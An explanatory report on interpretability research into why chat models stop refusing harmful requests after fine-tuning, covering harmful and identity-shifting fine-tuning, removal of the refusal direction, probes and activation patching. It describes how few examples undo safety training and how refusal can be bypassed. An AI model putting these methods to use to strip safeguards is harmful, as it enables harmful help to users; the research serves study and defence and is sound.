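# Recognition of harmful requests in language models that have stopped refusing

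## Background: refusing a request and recognising that it is harmful

A chat model is a large language model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Part of that training teaches it to decline some requests, such as a request for help building a bomb. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, and it usually opens with words such as "Sorry" or "I cannot".

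For a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, its internal state must differ between the two, and that difference must affect its reply. Researchers say that a model recognises harm when it meets the first condition. This use of "recognises" does not imply awareness.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, can make a chat model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. The model may no longer recognise that the requests are harmful, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. Its replies can be identical in both cases, so researchers have had to examine the computation that produces them.

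### How chat models learn to refuse, and how quickly they stop

The simplest form of refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful queries paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe safety alignment this way in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. A well-known side effect is over-refusal, in which the model also starts to decline some harmless requests.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 for safety in two stages. In the supervised stage, the model learned to imitate example replies to safety-related prompts. In the reinforcement learning stage, it wrote its own replies, a grader scored them, and training made replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The training aimed to make the models either comply fully or refuse outright. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead rewarded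 the most helpful reply that its safety policy allows, so a question with both innocent and dangerous uses can get a general answer without operational detail, while plainly harmful requests still get a refusal.

Developers usually mix safety examples in with the rest of a model's training data. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers publish their training data, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the list. Olmo 3 trains on about 2.1 million supervised examples, then on about 150,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. One safety dataset, CoCoNot, contributes 10,957 of the examples (about 0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs (about 1.5%).

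Undoing safety training takes far less data than the training itself. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) further trained two safety-trained models on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, a process called "harmful fine-tuning" in the rest of this report. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5, and measured the share of replies that received the worst grade. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten training examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples raised it from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to 80.3%. The test instructions didn't overlap with the training examples, so the models' compliance had generalised well beyond the requests they were trained on.

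Qi and colleagues also found that benign fine-tuning, further training on harmless data, weakens refusal. One pass over Alpaca, a standard collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised the share of harmful requests answered from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. They suggested two possible causes, "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites what earlier training put in place, and a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. They also took the small amount of harmful fine-tuning needed to undo refusal as a sign that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. This sits uneasily with the idea of forgetting, because losing the knowledge of what harm looks like would be a deep change, and a model whose safety training was only superficial may have had little to forget.

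Newer models are no more robust to fine-tuning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six open models from four families on 100 harmful examples each. Refusal rates fell from 0.91–1.00 to 0.00–0.06. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found that an automatic safety score fell from about 5 to below 1 as Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 ordinary, harmless instructions.

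A study that reports "refusals fell to zero" and one that reports "harmful answers rose to 90%" measure related but different things. Harmful compliance is a reply that gives the harmful help the user asked for, and a reply can lack a refusal without giving that help. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 replies both by searching for refusal phrases and by using a classifier that judges whether the content is unsafe. The two scores disagreed on 9,653 replies. Most of these contained no refusal phrase, but the classifier rated them safe, for example because the reply only restated the request and remarked that doing this is illegal.

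### Hidden states and the difference between two averages

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and it updates these vectors in a series of steps called layers. (Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model often used in this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.) At each layer, the model adds to each vector the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network that works on each position separately. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, which determine how likely a reply is to begin with "Sorry".

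A token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so it matters which position a researcher reads. The hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction can depend on the whole request. After that token come a few fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. The model uses the hidden state at the last marker directly to choose the first word of its reply. The earlier position might therefore hold more information about the request and the later one more about the reply, but this would need to be tested.

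The commonest way to look for a concept in hidden states is to average. Write $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ for the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $i$ when the model processes prompt $t$. Given a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, the difference of means is

$$r_i^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmful}}}x_i^{(l)}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmless}}}x_i^{(l)}(t).$$

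The result is a vector that points from the harmless average to the harmful average, and its length is the distance between them. Whatever the two groups share cancels out. For example, if each hidden state had only two numbers, and the harmful prompts averaged (4, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 1), the difference would be (3, 0). The second number, which might encode that all the prompts are in English, becomes zero. Any other average difference between the groups remains, including unintended ones such as length or vocabulary.

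A researcher can use a direction found this way to score a new prompt by measuring how far the prompt's hidden state lies along it. The researcher can also add the direction to the hidden states while the model runs and see whether the reply changes, which is called steering. Steering can provide evidence about causes because it intervenes on the model, whereas scoring shows only correlation.

### Probes and what AUC measures

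A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict a label, here harmful or harmless. The usual choice is logistic regression. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, $s = a\cdot x + c$, and turns it into a probability:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\cdot x+c)}}.$$

Training picks the weights $a$ and the constant $c$ that best fit a set of labelled prompts. The probe then labels a new prompt harmful when $s$ is above 0, which is the same as a probability above one half. The probe reads from the language model without changing it.

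Most studies report how well a probe does as an AUC (some write AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Take three harmful requests with scores 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones with scores 0.6, −0.3 and −1.2. There are nine ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one. The harmful request has the higher score in eight of them; the exception is 0.4 against 0.6. The AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie would count as half.)

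AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 3 from all six leaves it at 0.89. But all six scores are then below 0, so the probe labels everything harmless, and its accuracy drops from five out of six to three out of six.

Lee and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained a probe on each of six models before the harmful fine-tuning and applied it unchanged afterwards, at four depths and for three training runs per model, which makes 72 tests. The AUC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995. Accuracy at the old threshold ranged from 0.500, which is chance level on their balanced set, to 0.950, and it was 0.60 or lower in 49 of the 72 tests. The old threshold did worse the further the scores had shifted. Someone who saw only the AUCs would conclude that little had changed, while the accuracies alone would often suggest that the information had gone.

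Their probe is fixed, meaning that it was trained on the original model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one. A retrained probe is instead trained afresh on the fine-tuned model's own hidden states. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, used retrained probes to study three models before and after fine-tuning on 300 harmful pairs. They trained a separate probe for each layer of each version, on 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, and scored it on requests held out from its training. In the later layers the AUC stayed above 0.97 after fine-tuning, while the models gave harmful answers to about 97 to 98% of the harmful requests in a separate test.

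A fixed probe tests whether information about harmfulness is still in the same place in the hidden state, while a retrained probe tests whether it is there at all. Suppose again that the hidden state has two numbers. The original model puts harmful requests at (3, 0) and harmless ones at (−1, 0), and the fine-tuned model puts them at (0, 3) and (0, −1). A fixed probe that reads the first number now gets 0 for every request, so its AUC is 0.5. A retrained probe uses the second number and has an AUC of 1.0. Because the information has moved, any later part of the model that relied on the first number no longer receives it.

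If a retrained probe succeeds, a simple classifier can find some difference between harmful and harmless requests somewhere in the hidden state. Tian and colleagues say their probes show that harmfulness remains decodable, but do not prove that the original safety mechanism is unchanged. Success with a fixed probe is stronger evidence of continuity, since the old readout still ranks the requests mostly correctly. Failure of a fixed probe is weak evidence of loss, because the information may have moved. Neither kind of probe shows that the model uses the information it detects. A probe can also score well by picking up on vocabulary, and separate experiments are needed to test for this.

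### The refusal direction

Steering gives more direct evidence about causes, and the best-known steering result on refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction, computed as the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions, that controlled refusal. Removing it from the hidden states made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stop refusing and produce unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. Here, "refusal direction" means a direction that has both effects.

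In one example, Gemma 7B is asked for three benefits of yoga. The model normally lists them, but with the refusal direction added it declines, on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

That reply could mean that the direction represents harmfulness itself, and that adding it made yoga register as dangerous. This is hard to rule out because of how the team computed the direction. They compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, but a well-behaved chat model refuses nearly all of the first group and answers nearly all of the second, so an average over such prompts can't separate "this is harmful" from "decline this". The yoga reply doesn't settle the question either, since a model that has begun to decline usually goes on to warn about danger. Arditi and colleagues left the question open, writing that they use "refusal direction" to describe what the direction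 does, and that it could instead represent harm or danger, or nothing with a simple name.

Later work still treated the refusal direction as a measure of harmfulness, until Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, reported a distinct harmfulness direction, computed as the difference of means at the last token of the user's instruction. The claim that there is a single refusal direction has also needed amending. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering safety refusals as well as requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differ considerably in angle, but adding any of them makes the model refuse more in nearly the same way. The choice of direction mostly affects the style of the refusal.

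If a model's only representation of harm were the one that makes it refuse, a model that had stopped refusing would also have stopped recognising harmful requests. If the two are separate, refusal can disappear in more than one way, and the model may still recognise that a request is harmful when it complies.

### Three ways for refusals to vanish

A toy model with three numbers makes the possibilities precise. Let $h$ be the strength of the harm signal that a request produces inside the model, $w$ the weight that this signal has in the decision to refuse, and $b$ the push towards complying, which the signal has to overcome. The model refuses when

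$$w\cdot h-b>0.$$

Set $w=1$ and $b=1$, and let $h=3$ for harmful requests and $h=-1$ for harmless ones. A harmful request gives $3-1=2$, so the model refuses. A harmless one gives $-1-1=-2$, so the model answers.

Changing any one of the three numbers is enough to abolish refusal:

| | $w$ | $b$ | $h$, harmful | $h$, harmless | $w\cdot h-b$, harmful | $w\cdot h-b$, harmless | AUC of a probe on $h$ |
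|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 (refuses) | −2 | 1.0 |
| Recognition lost | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Link lost | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Override | 1 | 5 | 3 | −1 | −2 | −6 | 1.0 |

When recognition is lost, the model no longer detects harm, so the rest of the network gets no signal that distinguishes a request for a bomb from a request for a cake recipe. When the link is lost, the model detects harm as before, but that signal no longer makes it refuse. In an override, the signal still pushes the model towards refusal, but the push to comply is stronger.

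All three altered models answer every request, and a probe on $h$ can identify only the first. It gives the same perfect score for a lost link and for an override. Those two differ in how the model would respond to a stronger signal. With $w=0$, no value of $h$ produces a refusal, but with $b=5$, raising $h$ from 3 to 6 gives $6-5=1$, and the model refuses again.

Research on system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, gives some support to the idea that $b$ can move without $h$. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception and separates how well an observer tells two things apart from how readily the observer says yes. They tested 13 models on the same requests under different system prompts. Every model refused more readily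 under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, but the ability to separate unsafe from safe requests changed much less, and less consistently. This shows that willingness can shift largely by itself, but not that fine-tuning shifts it, because the models' weights stayed the same. The method also can't be used on models that have stopped refusing altogether, because it infers discrimination from which requests a model refuses.

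Real networks are more complicated than this three-number formula. The changes can combine. With $w=0.5$ and $b=2$, a harmful request gives $1.5-2=-0.5$, though neither change alone would have been enough to stop the refusal. A change in $h$ can also be equivalent to a change in $b$. If fine-tuning lowered $h$ by 4 for every request, refusals would vanish but harmful requests would still score above harmless ones, and in the formula this is the same as raising $b$ from 1 to 5. The decline that Lee and colleagues saw in their probe scores could be a shift of this kind, although the model may not rely on the quantity that the probe measures. The model also writes its reply one token at a time, so refusal isn't a single decision. In one of the fine-tuned models that Tian and colleagues examined, 32 test requests had at least a 90% chance of a refusal opening, and 22 of them still led to a reply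 that began by refusing and went on to give harmful content.

When fine-tuning stops a real chat model from refusing, does it remove the model's signal that a request is harmful, remove that signal's influence on the response, or add a push to comply that outweighs the signal?

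## Llama 2 after two kinds of fine-tuning: the first layer-by-layer comparison

Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked in *No Two Devils Alike* whether different kinds of fine-tuning that stop a model from refusing change the same things inside it. To their knowledge, nobody had compared the mechanisms before. They studied one model, the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-Chat, because its safety training was extensive and it refused more reliably than other open models.

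The team fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2. The explicitly trained model learned from ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The identity-shifted model learned from ten exchanges that contain nothing harmful but present the model as an assistant that always obeys. Both kinds of training set come from 2023 experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues.

In the test from those experiments, GPT-4 grades replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (worst). The original model averaged close to 1, while both fine-tuned models averaged about 4.5, with roughly three quarters of their replies graded 5. The team deliberately picked versions of the two fine-tuned models with similar scores, so any internal difference between them is unlikely to mean only that one had lost more of its safety training.

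### Three stages of a refusal

Leong and colleagues divide a refusal into three stages. In the first, recognition, the model detects harmful features in the request and turns them into an internal refusal signal. In the second, it converts that signal into an opening word such as "Sorry". In the third, it completes the refusal, perhaps with a reason or a safer suggestion, without going on to produce harmful content. They made the opening a separate stage because earlier work had shown that manipulating a reply's first words is a very effective way to bypass a model's safeguards.

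The paper's recognition stage covers both detecting harm and passing the signal on, which correspond to $h$ and part of $w$ in the three-number formula. Its conclusion that harmful fine-tuning targets this stage could therefore mean that the model no longer detects harm, or that it still does but no longer passes the signal on.

To trace how the original model handles harmful requests, the team used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They wrote 55 pairs of nearly identical requests, like "How can I make a bomb" and "How can I make a pie". While the model processed the harmless request, they replaced one hidden state with the corresponding one from the harmful run. If this made the model more likely to say "Sorry", the copied state carried information that leads to refusal.

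They measured the effect in logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. With $z$ for a logit, the measure is

$$\delta=\frac{z_{\text{patched}}[\text{Sorry}]-z_{\text{harmless}}[\text{Sure}]}{z_{\text{harmful}}[\text{Sorry}]-z_{\text{harmless}}[\text{Sure}]}.$$

Suppose "Sorry" has a logit of 20 after the harmful request and "Sure" has 12 after the harmless one. If a patch raises the logit of "Sorry" to 18 in the harmless run, then $\delta=(18-12)/(20-12)=0.75$. A value of 1 means that copying one hidden state fully restored the logit of "Sorry".

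In the early layers, patches on the harmful words had the largest effect. At around layer 10 the information moved to the start of the marker that closes the user's turn, and at around layer 14 it reached the last tokens of the prompt. Later layers turned it into a refusal signal. This is good causal evidence, but only about the original model. The paired requests differ in only a few words, so length and style can't explain the result.

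### The harm signal after fine-tuning

Leong and colleagues studied the fine-tuned models with fixed probes. At each layer of the original model, they computed the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the prompt, and scored new prompts along that direction. They built the probes from half of a set of 110 harmful requests they had written and 110 harmless ones from Alpaca. They tested the probes on the other half, and on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, mixed with harmless requests from a different source. They reported AUC and F1, which combines the fraction of harmful requests the probe detects with the fraction of its detections that are correct. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on the threshold.

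In the original model, the probes separated the two groups well from about layer 14 to the last layer, which agrees with the patching result. Their performance on the identity-shifted model closely matched the original at every layer. On the explicitly trained model, it matched the original from layer 14 to layer 19, then became much worse.

The identity-shifted model gave harmful answers, but its hidden states still separated harmful from harmless requests along the same directions as before fine-tuning. The explicitly trained model also kept the distinction in its middle layers. Leong and colleagues suggest using probes at layers 14 to 16 to detect harmful requests in fine-tuned copies of a model, without a separate safety classifier.

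The drop after layer 19 is harder to interpret, because a fixed probe can do worse whether the information was lost or only moved, and the team trained no new probes on the fine-tuned models. When Tian and colleagues later retrained probes on three other models, the late layers still separated the two groups almost perfectly. This makes it more likely that the information moved than that it was lost, though they didn't test Llama 2. Fixed probes don't always fail after harmful fine-tuning. When Lee and colleagues applied them to Llama-3.1-8B after such fine-tuning, the AUC stayed between 0.892 and 0.997 in all 24 tests.

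Leong and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the hidden states, using the straight-line distance between the original and fine-tuned models' hidden states for the same request. In the explicitly trained model, the hidden states for harmful requests moved considerably further than those for harmless ones. This is unsurprising, since all ten of its training requests were harmful. In the identity-shifted model, the hidden states for both kinds of request moved about equally far, roughly as far as those for harmless requests had moved in the explicitly trained model. The team took this to mean that identity shifting moves hidden states in a way that is "orthogonal to the direction of harmfulness".

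Orthogonal means at right angles. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the first encodes harmfulness, with harmful requests at (3, 0) and harmless ones at (−1, 0). Adding (0, 2) to both moves each by a distance of 2 but doesn't change the first number, so a harmfulness probe gives the same scores as before.

Equal distances don't establish this, however. Adding (−2, 0) to both groups also moves each by a distance of 2, but this shift runs entirely along the harmfulness direction and leaves harmful requests at 1 and harmless ones at −3. The direct test is the angle between the shift $s$ and the harmfulness direction $d$,

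$$\cos\theta=\frac{s\cdot d}{\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert},$$

which is 0 when the two are orthogonal. The team inferred the orthogonality from distances and did not measure the angle. The probe results are somewhat better support for the claim, because a large common shift along the harmfulness direction would usually upset F1, even though it would leave AUC unchanged.

The two kinds of shift would also explain the missing refusals differently. A shift of (−2, 0) weakens the harm signal for every request, which could be enough to stop refusals. An orthogonal shift doesn't weaken the harm signal, so the refusals must have stopped for some other reason.

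### The first word of the reply

For the opening stage, Leong and colleagues collected the 30 most common candidates for the first token of a reply to a harmful request and compared each token's average logit before and after fine-tuning. They counted a token as suppressed if its average logit fell by more than 1, and as boosted if it rose by more than 1.

| Change in average logit | Explicitly trained | Identity-shifted |
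|---|---|---|
| "I" | −14.9 | −6.6 |
| "Sorry" | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| "Unfortunately" | −7.2 | −2.7 |
| "Here" | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| Largest rise | +12.9 ("1") | +9.1 ("Ful") |
| Average of suppressed tokens | −7.0 | −3.9 |
| Average of boosted tokens | +4.1 | +3.9 |

Most of the suppressed tokens typically begin a refusal, though a few, such as "Hello", don't. The token "1" usually begins a numbered list. In the identity-shifted model, "Of", as in "Of course", also rose sharply, by 8.6.

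These logit changes have a large effect on the odds, because the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. In the explicitly trained model, the logit for "Sorry" fell by 10.3 and the logit for "Here" rose by 3.7, so the gap between them moved by 14.0, which multiplies the odds of "Here" against "Sorry" by $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. In the identity-shifted model, the gap moved by 9.6, which multiplies the odds by about 15,000. The logits for compliant openings rose by similar amounts in both models, but those for refusals fell nearly twice as far in the explicitly trained one.

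The team then looked for the parts of the network behind these changes, using the logit lens. This technique takes the vector that attention or the MLP (a small network applied at each position) adds at a layer and converts it directly into logits, which gives an estimate of how much each part raises or lowers a given word's logit.

In both fine-tuned models, the MLP in the last layer contributed the most. It pushed the model strongly toward compliant openings and had little or no effect on the refusal words. Attention above layer 23 also pushed the model toward compliant openings. Leong and colleagues say the combined effect "overwhelms" the signals from lower and middle layers.

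The two models differed in their later layers. In the explicitly trained model, the MLPs at roughly layers 18 to 23 promoted refusal words less than before, whereas identity shifting barely changed the MLPs' effect on these words. Refusal words still became less likely in the identity-shifted model, presumably mostly through attention. The fixed probes also start to fail on the explicitly trained model at layers 18 to 23. The team infers that harmful fine-tuning interrupts the refusal signal by reducing what these MLPs contribute to it.

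More recent work on unmodified models makes this plausible. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 chat models with the base models they were built from. They measured how much each part of the network raised refusal words relative to compliant ones, and how much larger this effect was for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In all 18 chat models, the MLPs contributed more than attention. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contribution in the base models and 64% in the chat models. If refusals come mostly from late MLPs, fine-tuning can stop them there without affecting the earlier layers that detect harm.

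The logit results suggest another explanation for the probe's drop after layer 19. The probe reads the token from which the model chooses its first word, so in the upper layers it will partly separate refusals from answers. In the explicitly trained model, where "Sorry" lost about ten logits, the probe could fail because the model is no longer preparing to refuse, even if information about harm is still present. In the identity-shifted model, "Sorry" lost only half as much and the probe kept working. This explanation fits the results at least as well as a loss of harm information does. Leong, Yin and colleagues later found in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025) that safety decisions in a range of chat models rely heavily on the fixed tokens between the user's instruction and the reply, which is where this probe reads.

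Other experiments on the same model confirm the importance of the reply's opening, because most of the damage from fine-tuning depended on changing it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. After six training steps, the share of harmful instructions that the model answered had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions had changed most at the first few tokens of the reply. The team then repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens. After full training on the harmful examples, 4.6% of replies were harmful with the penalty, compared with 88.9% without it. For identity shifting, the figures were 8.1% and 79.5%.

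### Continuing a refusal

The third experiment tested whether a fine-tuned model would complete a refusal if given the beginning of one. For each harmful request, Leong and colleagues sampled five refusals from the original model, cut them off at various lengths, and had the fine-tuned models continue them. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each continuation was unsafe. They divided the number of unsafe replies by the number the same model gave without the supplied opening. For a model that normally gives unsafe replies to 80% of requests, a ratio of 0.5 would mean that it gave unsafe replies to 40% when supplied with the opening.

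The ratio was still around 0.5 after 50 tokens of refusal, which is typically enough for an apology, a refusal and the start of an explanation. The identity-shifted model generally did worse than the explicitly trained one. Adding Llama 2's standard safety system prompt, an instruction to avoid harmful content, improved the results only slightly.

A model that had lost its safety training might behave this way. The base model, Llama-2-7B, can be used to check this because it never had safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful instructions when it could begin its replies freely. When they made its replies begin with "I cannot", the share fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The corresponding ratios to the original share are 0.24 and 0.03. They point out that text that begins as a refusal normally continues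 as one, and that a model should already learn this pattern in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

The two teams used different requests and different judges, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. But the fine-tuned chat models kept to a refusal much less reliably than a model that had never had safety training, even though they were given much more of the refusal to continue from. Erasing the safety training would not alone produce this, so fine-tuning probably also taught the models to deliver the requested content however the reply had begun.

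The ranking of the two models at this stage may not hold elsewhere. In *No, of Course I Can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on 5,000 examples. When replies had to open with a refusal, the identity-shifted model gave harmful replies 5% of the time, and the explicitly trained model did so 78% of the time.

### Lost recognition, lost link or override

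For the identity-shifted model, lost recognition is the least likely of the three explanations. The old probes still worked in every layer from 14 upwards, and a fixed probe can't succeed by finding a new difference between the groups. An override fits best, because the harm signal stays in place, the late layers push strongly towards compliant words, and the model goes on to comply even after a long refusal. A partly weakened link may also contribute, since the logit for "Sorry" fell by about five.

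The explicitly trained model shows signs of both a weaker link and an override. Its middle-layer MLPs support refusal less, which corresponds to a lower $w$, and its last layer favours compliance more, which corresponds to a higher $b$. The upper layers may also have lost some recognition, and only a retrained probe could rule this out. But the middle layers still separated harmful from harmless requests, so the model can't have lost the distinction altogether.

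Leong and colleagues did not test how the model responds to a stronger harm signal, which would distinguish a lost link from an override. They used the logit lens, which shows what each part of the network contributes directly to the next word but does not involve changing any part to see what follows. They did predict that steering might work poorly on such models, because the upper layers tend to override signals from below.

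Lee and colleagues later ran a related intervention on newer models after harmful fine-tuning. They replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden states with those of the original model, one layer at a time, for both the prompt and every token of the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, this restored much of the refusal when the replaced layer was around layer 15 to 17 or later, even though the layers above it kept all their fine-tuning changes. In that model, the upper layers did not override a refusal signal that reached them intact. However, the copied hidden states contain everything the original model had computed by that point, so the result doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the harm signal.

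The same team then froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B and again fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, changing only the layers above. Refusals still fell to between 0% and 1%, but copying in the original hidden states now restored them only from layer 27 or 28. Fine-tuning can evidently stop a model from refusing by changing different layers, so the changes around layers 18 to 23 in Llama 2 may not be typical.

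Ten training examples may be enough to change how a model opens its replies but too few to change much about how it represents requests. Thousands of examples could have a deeper effect. Each comparison in Leong and colleagues' study also involves a single original model, so the contrast between explicit training and identity shifting could be partly specific to Llama 2.

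## An experiment that separates harmfulness from refusal inside the model

Leong and colleagues applied their probes at the last token of the prompt, where a probe can detect either harm in the request or a refusal the model is about to produce. Zhao and colleagues looked for a place in the prompt where the two can be distinguished. They studied chat versions of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Most of their experiments needed no fine-tuning, because ordinary chat models already answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

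### Two positions and four groups of requests

The team first found that the models refused harmful instructions much less often when the prompt left out the fixed markers that normally follow the user's instruction. The markers contain no information about the request, so the models seemed to use those positions to turn what they had already read into a refusal. The team therefore compared the hidden states at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

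At each position they formed one cluster from harmful instructions that the model refused and another from harmless instructions that it answered. A gap between the two could again reflect either harmfulness or refusal. To tell which, the team took the model's mistakes (harmful instructions it answered and harmless ones it refused) and measured which cluster each one's hidden state was closer to. None of these instructions used tricks to get round the model's safeguards.

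| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the instruction, the mistakes group by what the user asked for, but at the end of the prompt they group by what the model is about to do.

The team also tested the neighbouring positions, including every marker after the instruction. The first pattern, in which both kinds of mistake group with requests of the same harmfulness, held in all the models only at the last token of the instruction. A researcher who reads one token too late can therefore get a different result.

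Zhao and colleagues point out another possible explanation for the pattern at the end of the prompt. The hidden states there might still encode harmfulness, but incorrectly. If the model misclassified a harmless request as harmful, it would refuse, and the hidden state would fall in the harmful cluster. The model would have to classify the request correctly at one token and incorrectly a few tokens later, which seems odd but is possible. Clustering can't rule this out, so the team turned to steering.

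### A question that turns the answers around

The harmfulness direction is taken at the end of the instruction and runs from the centre of the harmless cluster to the centre of the harmful one. The refusal direction is taken at the end of the prompt. Adding either direction makes the models refuse harmless instructions. As with the yoga reply, such a refusal doesn't show whether the model now registers the request as dangerous or has only started to decline.

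The team designed the reply-inversion task to tell harmfulness and refusal apart. The prompt tells the model that a user wants to make a cake and asks whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pattern, in which a harmful request gets a negative reply and the reply to a harmless one may begin with "Certainly". The answer should change to "Certainly" if steering makes the cake seem harmful, but stay "No" if steering only makes the model produce words of refusal.

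Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with the cake and with a bomb, for which the unsteered model answers "Certainly":

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

Adding the harmfulness direction to an ordinary request produces refusals, but adding it in the reply-inversion task produces the affirmative "Certainly". A simple push towards certain words can't explain both results. In both cases, the model treats the request as harmful. The refusal direction's effects do fit a push towards negative words, since adding it produces a refusal in the first setting and "No" in the second.

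The bomb request is more informative about the refusal direction than the cake request, because the answer about the cake is already "No" and a direction with no effect would leave it unchanged. Adding the refusal direction changes the answer about the bomb from "Certainly" to "No", which denies that the request could cause harm. A direction that strengthened the model's sense of danger would not produce that change.

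A commenter on the team's forum post objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal, because a model that refused would decline to answer the question. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction makes the model produce tokens that express refusal in whatever form the context allows. They expected that without the forced choice, the steered model would sometimes decline and sometimes still say something like "No". They left open whether models represent declining to answer itself or only the words that usually go with it.

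The forced choice could also hide a change in the model's judgment. Suppose the refusal direction made the cake seem somewhat more harmful and also made the word "No" much more likely. The model would still answer "No". So the task provides good evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the judgment, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not.

Removing the refusal direction is another way to test the second point. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) did this in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, then gave the models 48 forced-choice questions about right and wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on the moral questions went from 0.875 to 0.812, a change within the range that removing random directions produced. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals fell only from 90% to 47.5%, but accuracy dropped from 0.75 to 0.604, compared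 with about 0.747 after removing random directions. Moral judgment isn't the same as recognising a harmful request, but the Llama result suggests that the separation is less clean in some model families than in others.

### How different the two directions are

Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction is only about 0.1, so moving a hidden state ten units along one direction moves it only about one unit along the other. When steering with the harmfulness direction causes refusals, the cause is therefore probably later computation that turns the harm signal into a refusal, rather than the small overlap between the directions. This is what one would expect if the model refuses because a request is harmful.

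Reblitz-Richardson found a similar value, 0.16, in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. The harmfulness direction separated harmful from harmless requests very well in this model, with their averages about five standard deviations apart.

A low cosine alone can't establish that the model has two concepts, however, because researchers can compute both directions from the same harmful and harmless prompts and change only the token they read. The hidden states at the last word of a request and at a formatting marker may differ in many ways unrelated to harm or refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson read both directions at the end of the instruction in GPT-OSS-20B, the cosine was 0.977 (after rescaling the numbers in the hidden state to a common spread). The prompts behind the two averages were so similar that a cosine near 1 was almost guaranteed, but the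 result still means that the choice of position accounts for much of the difference between the directions.

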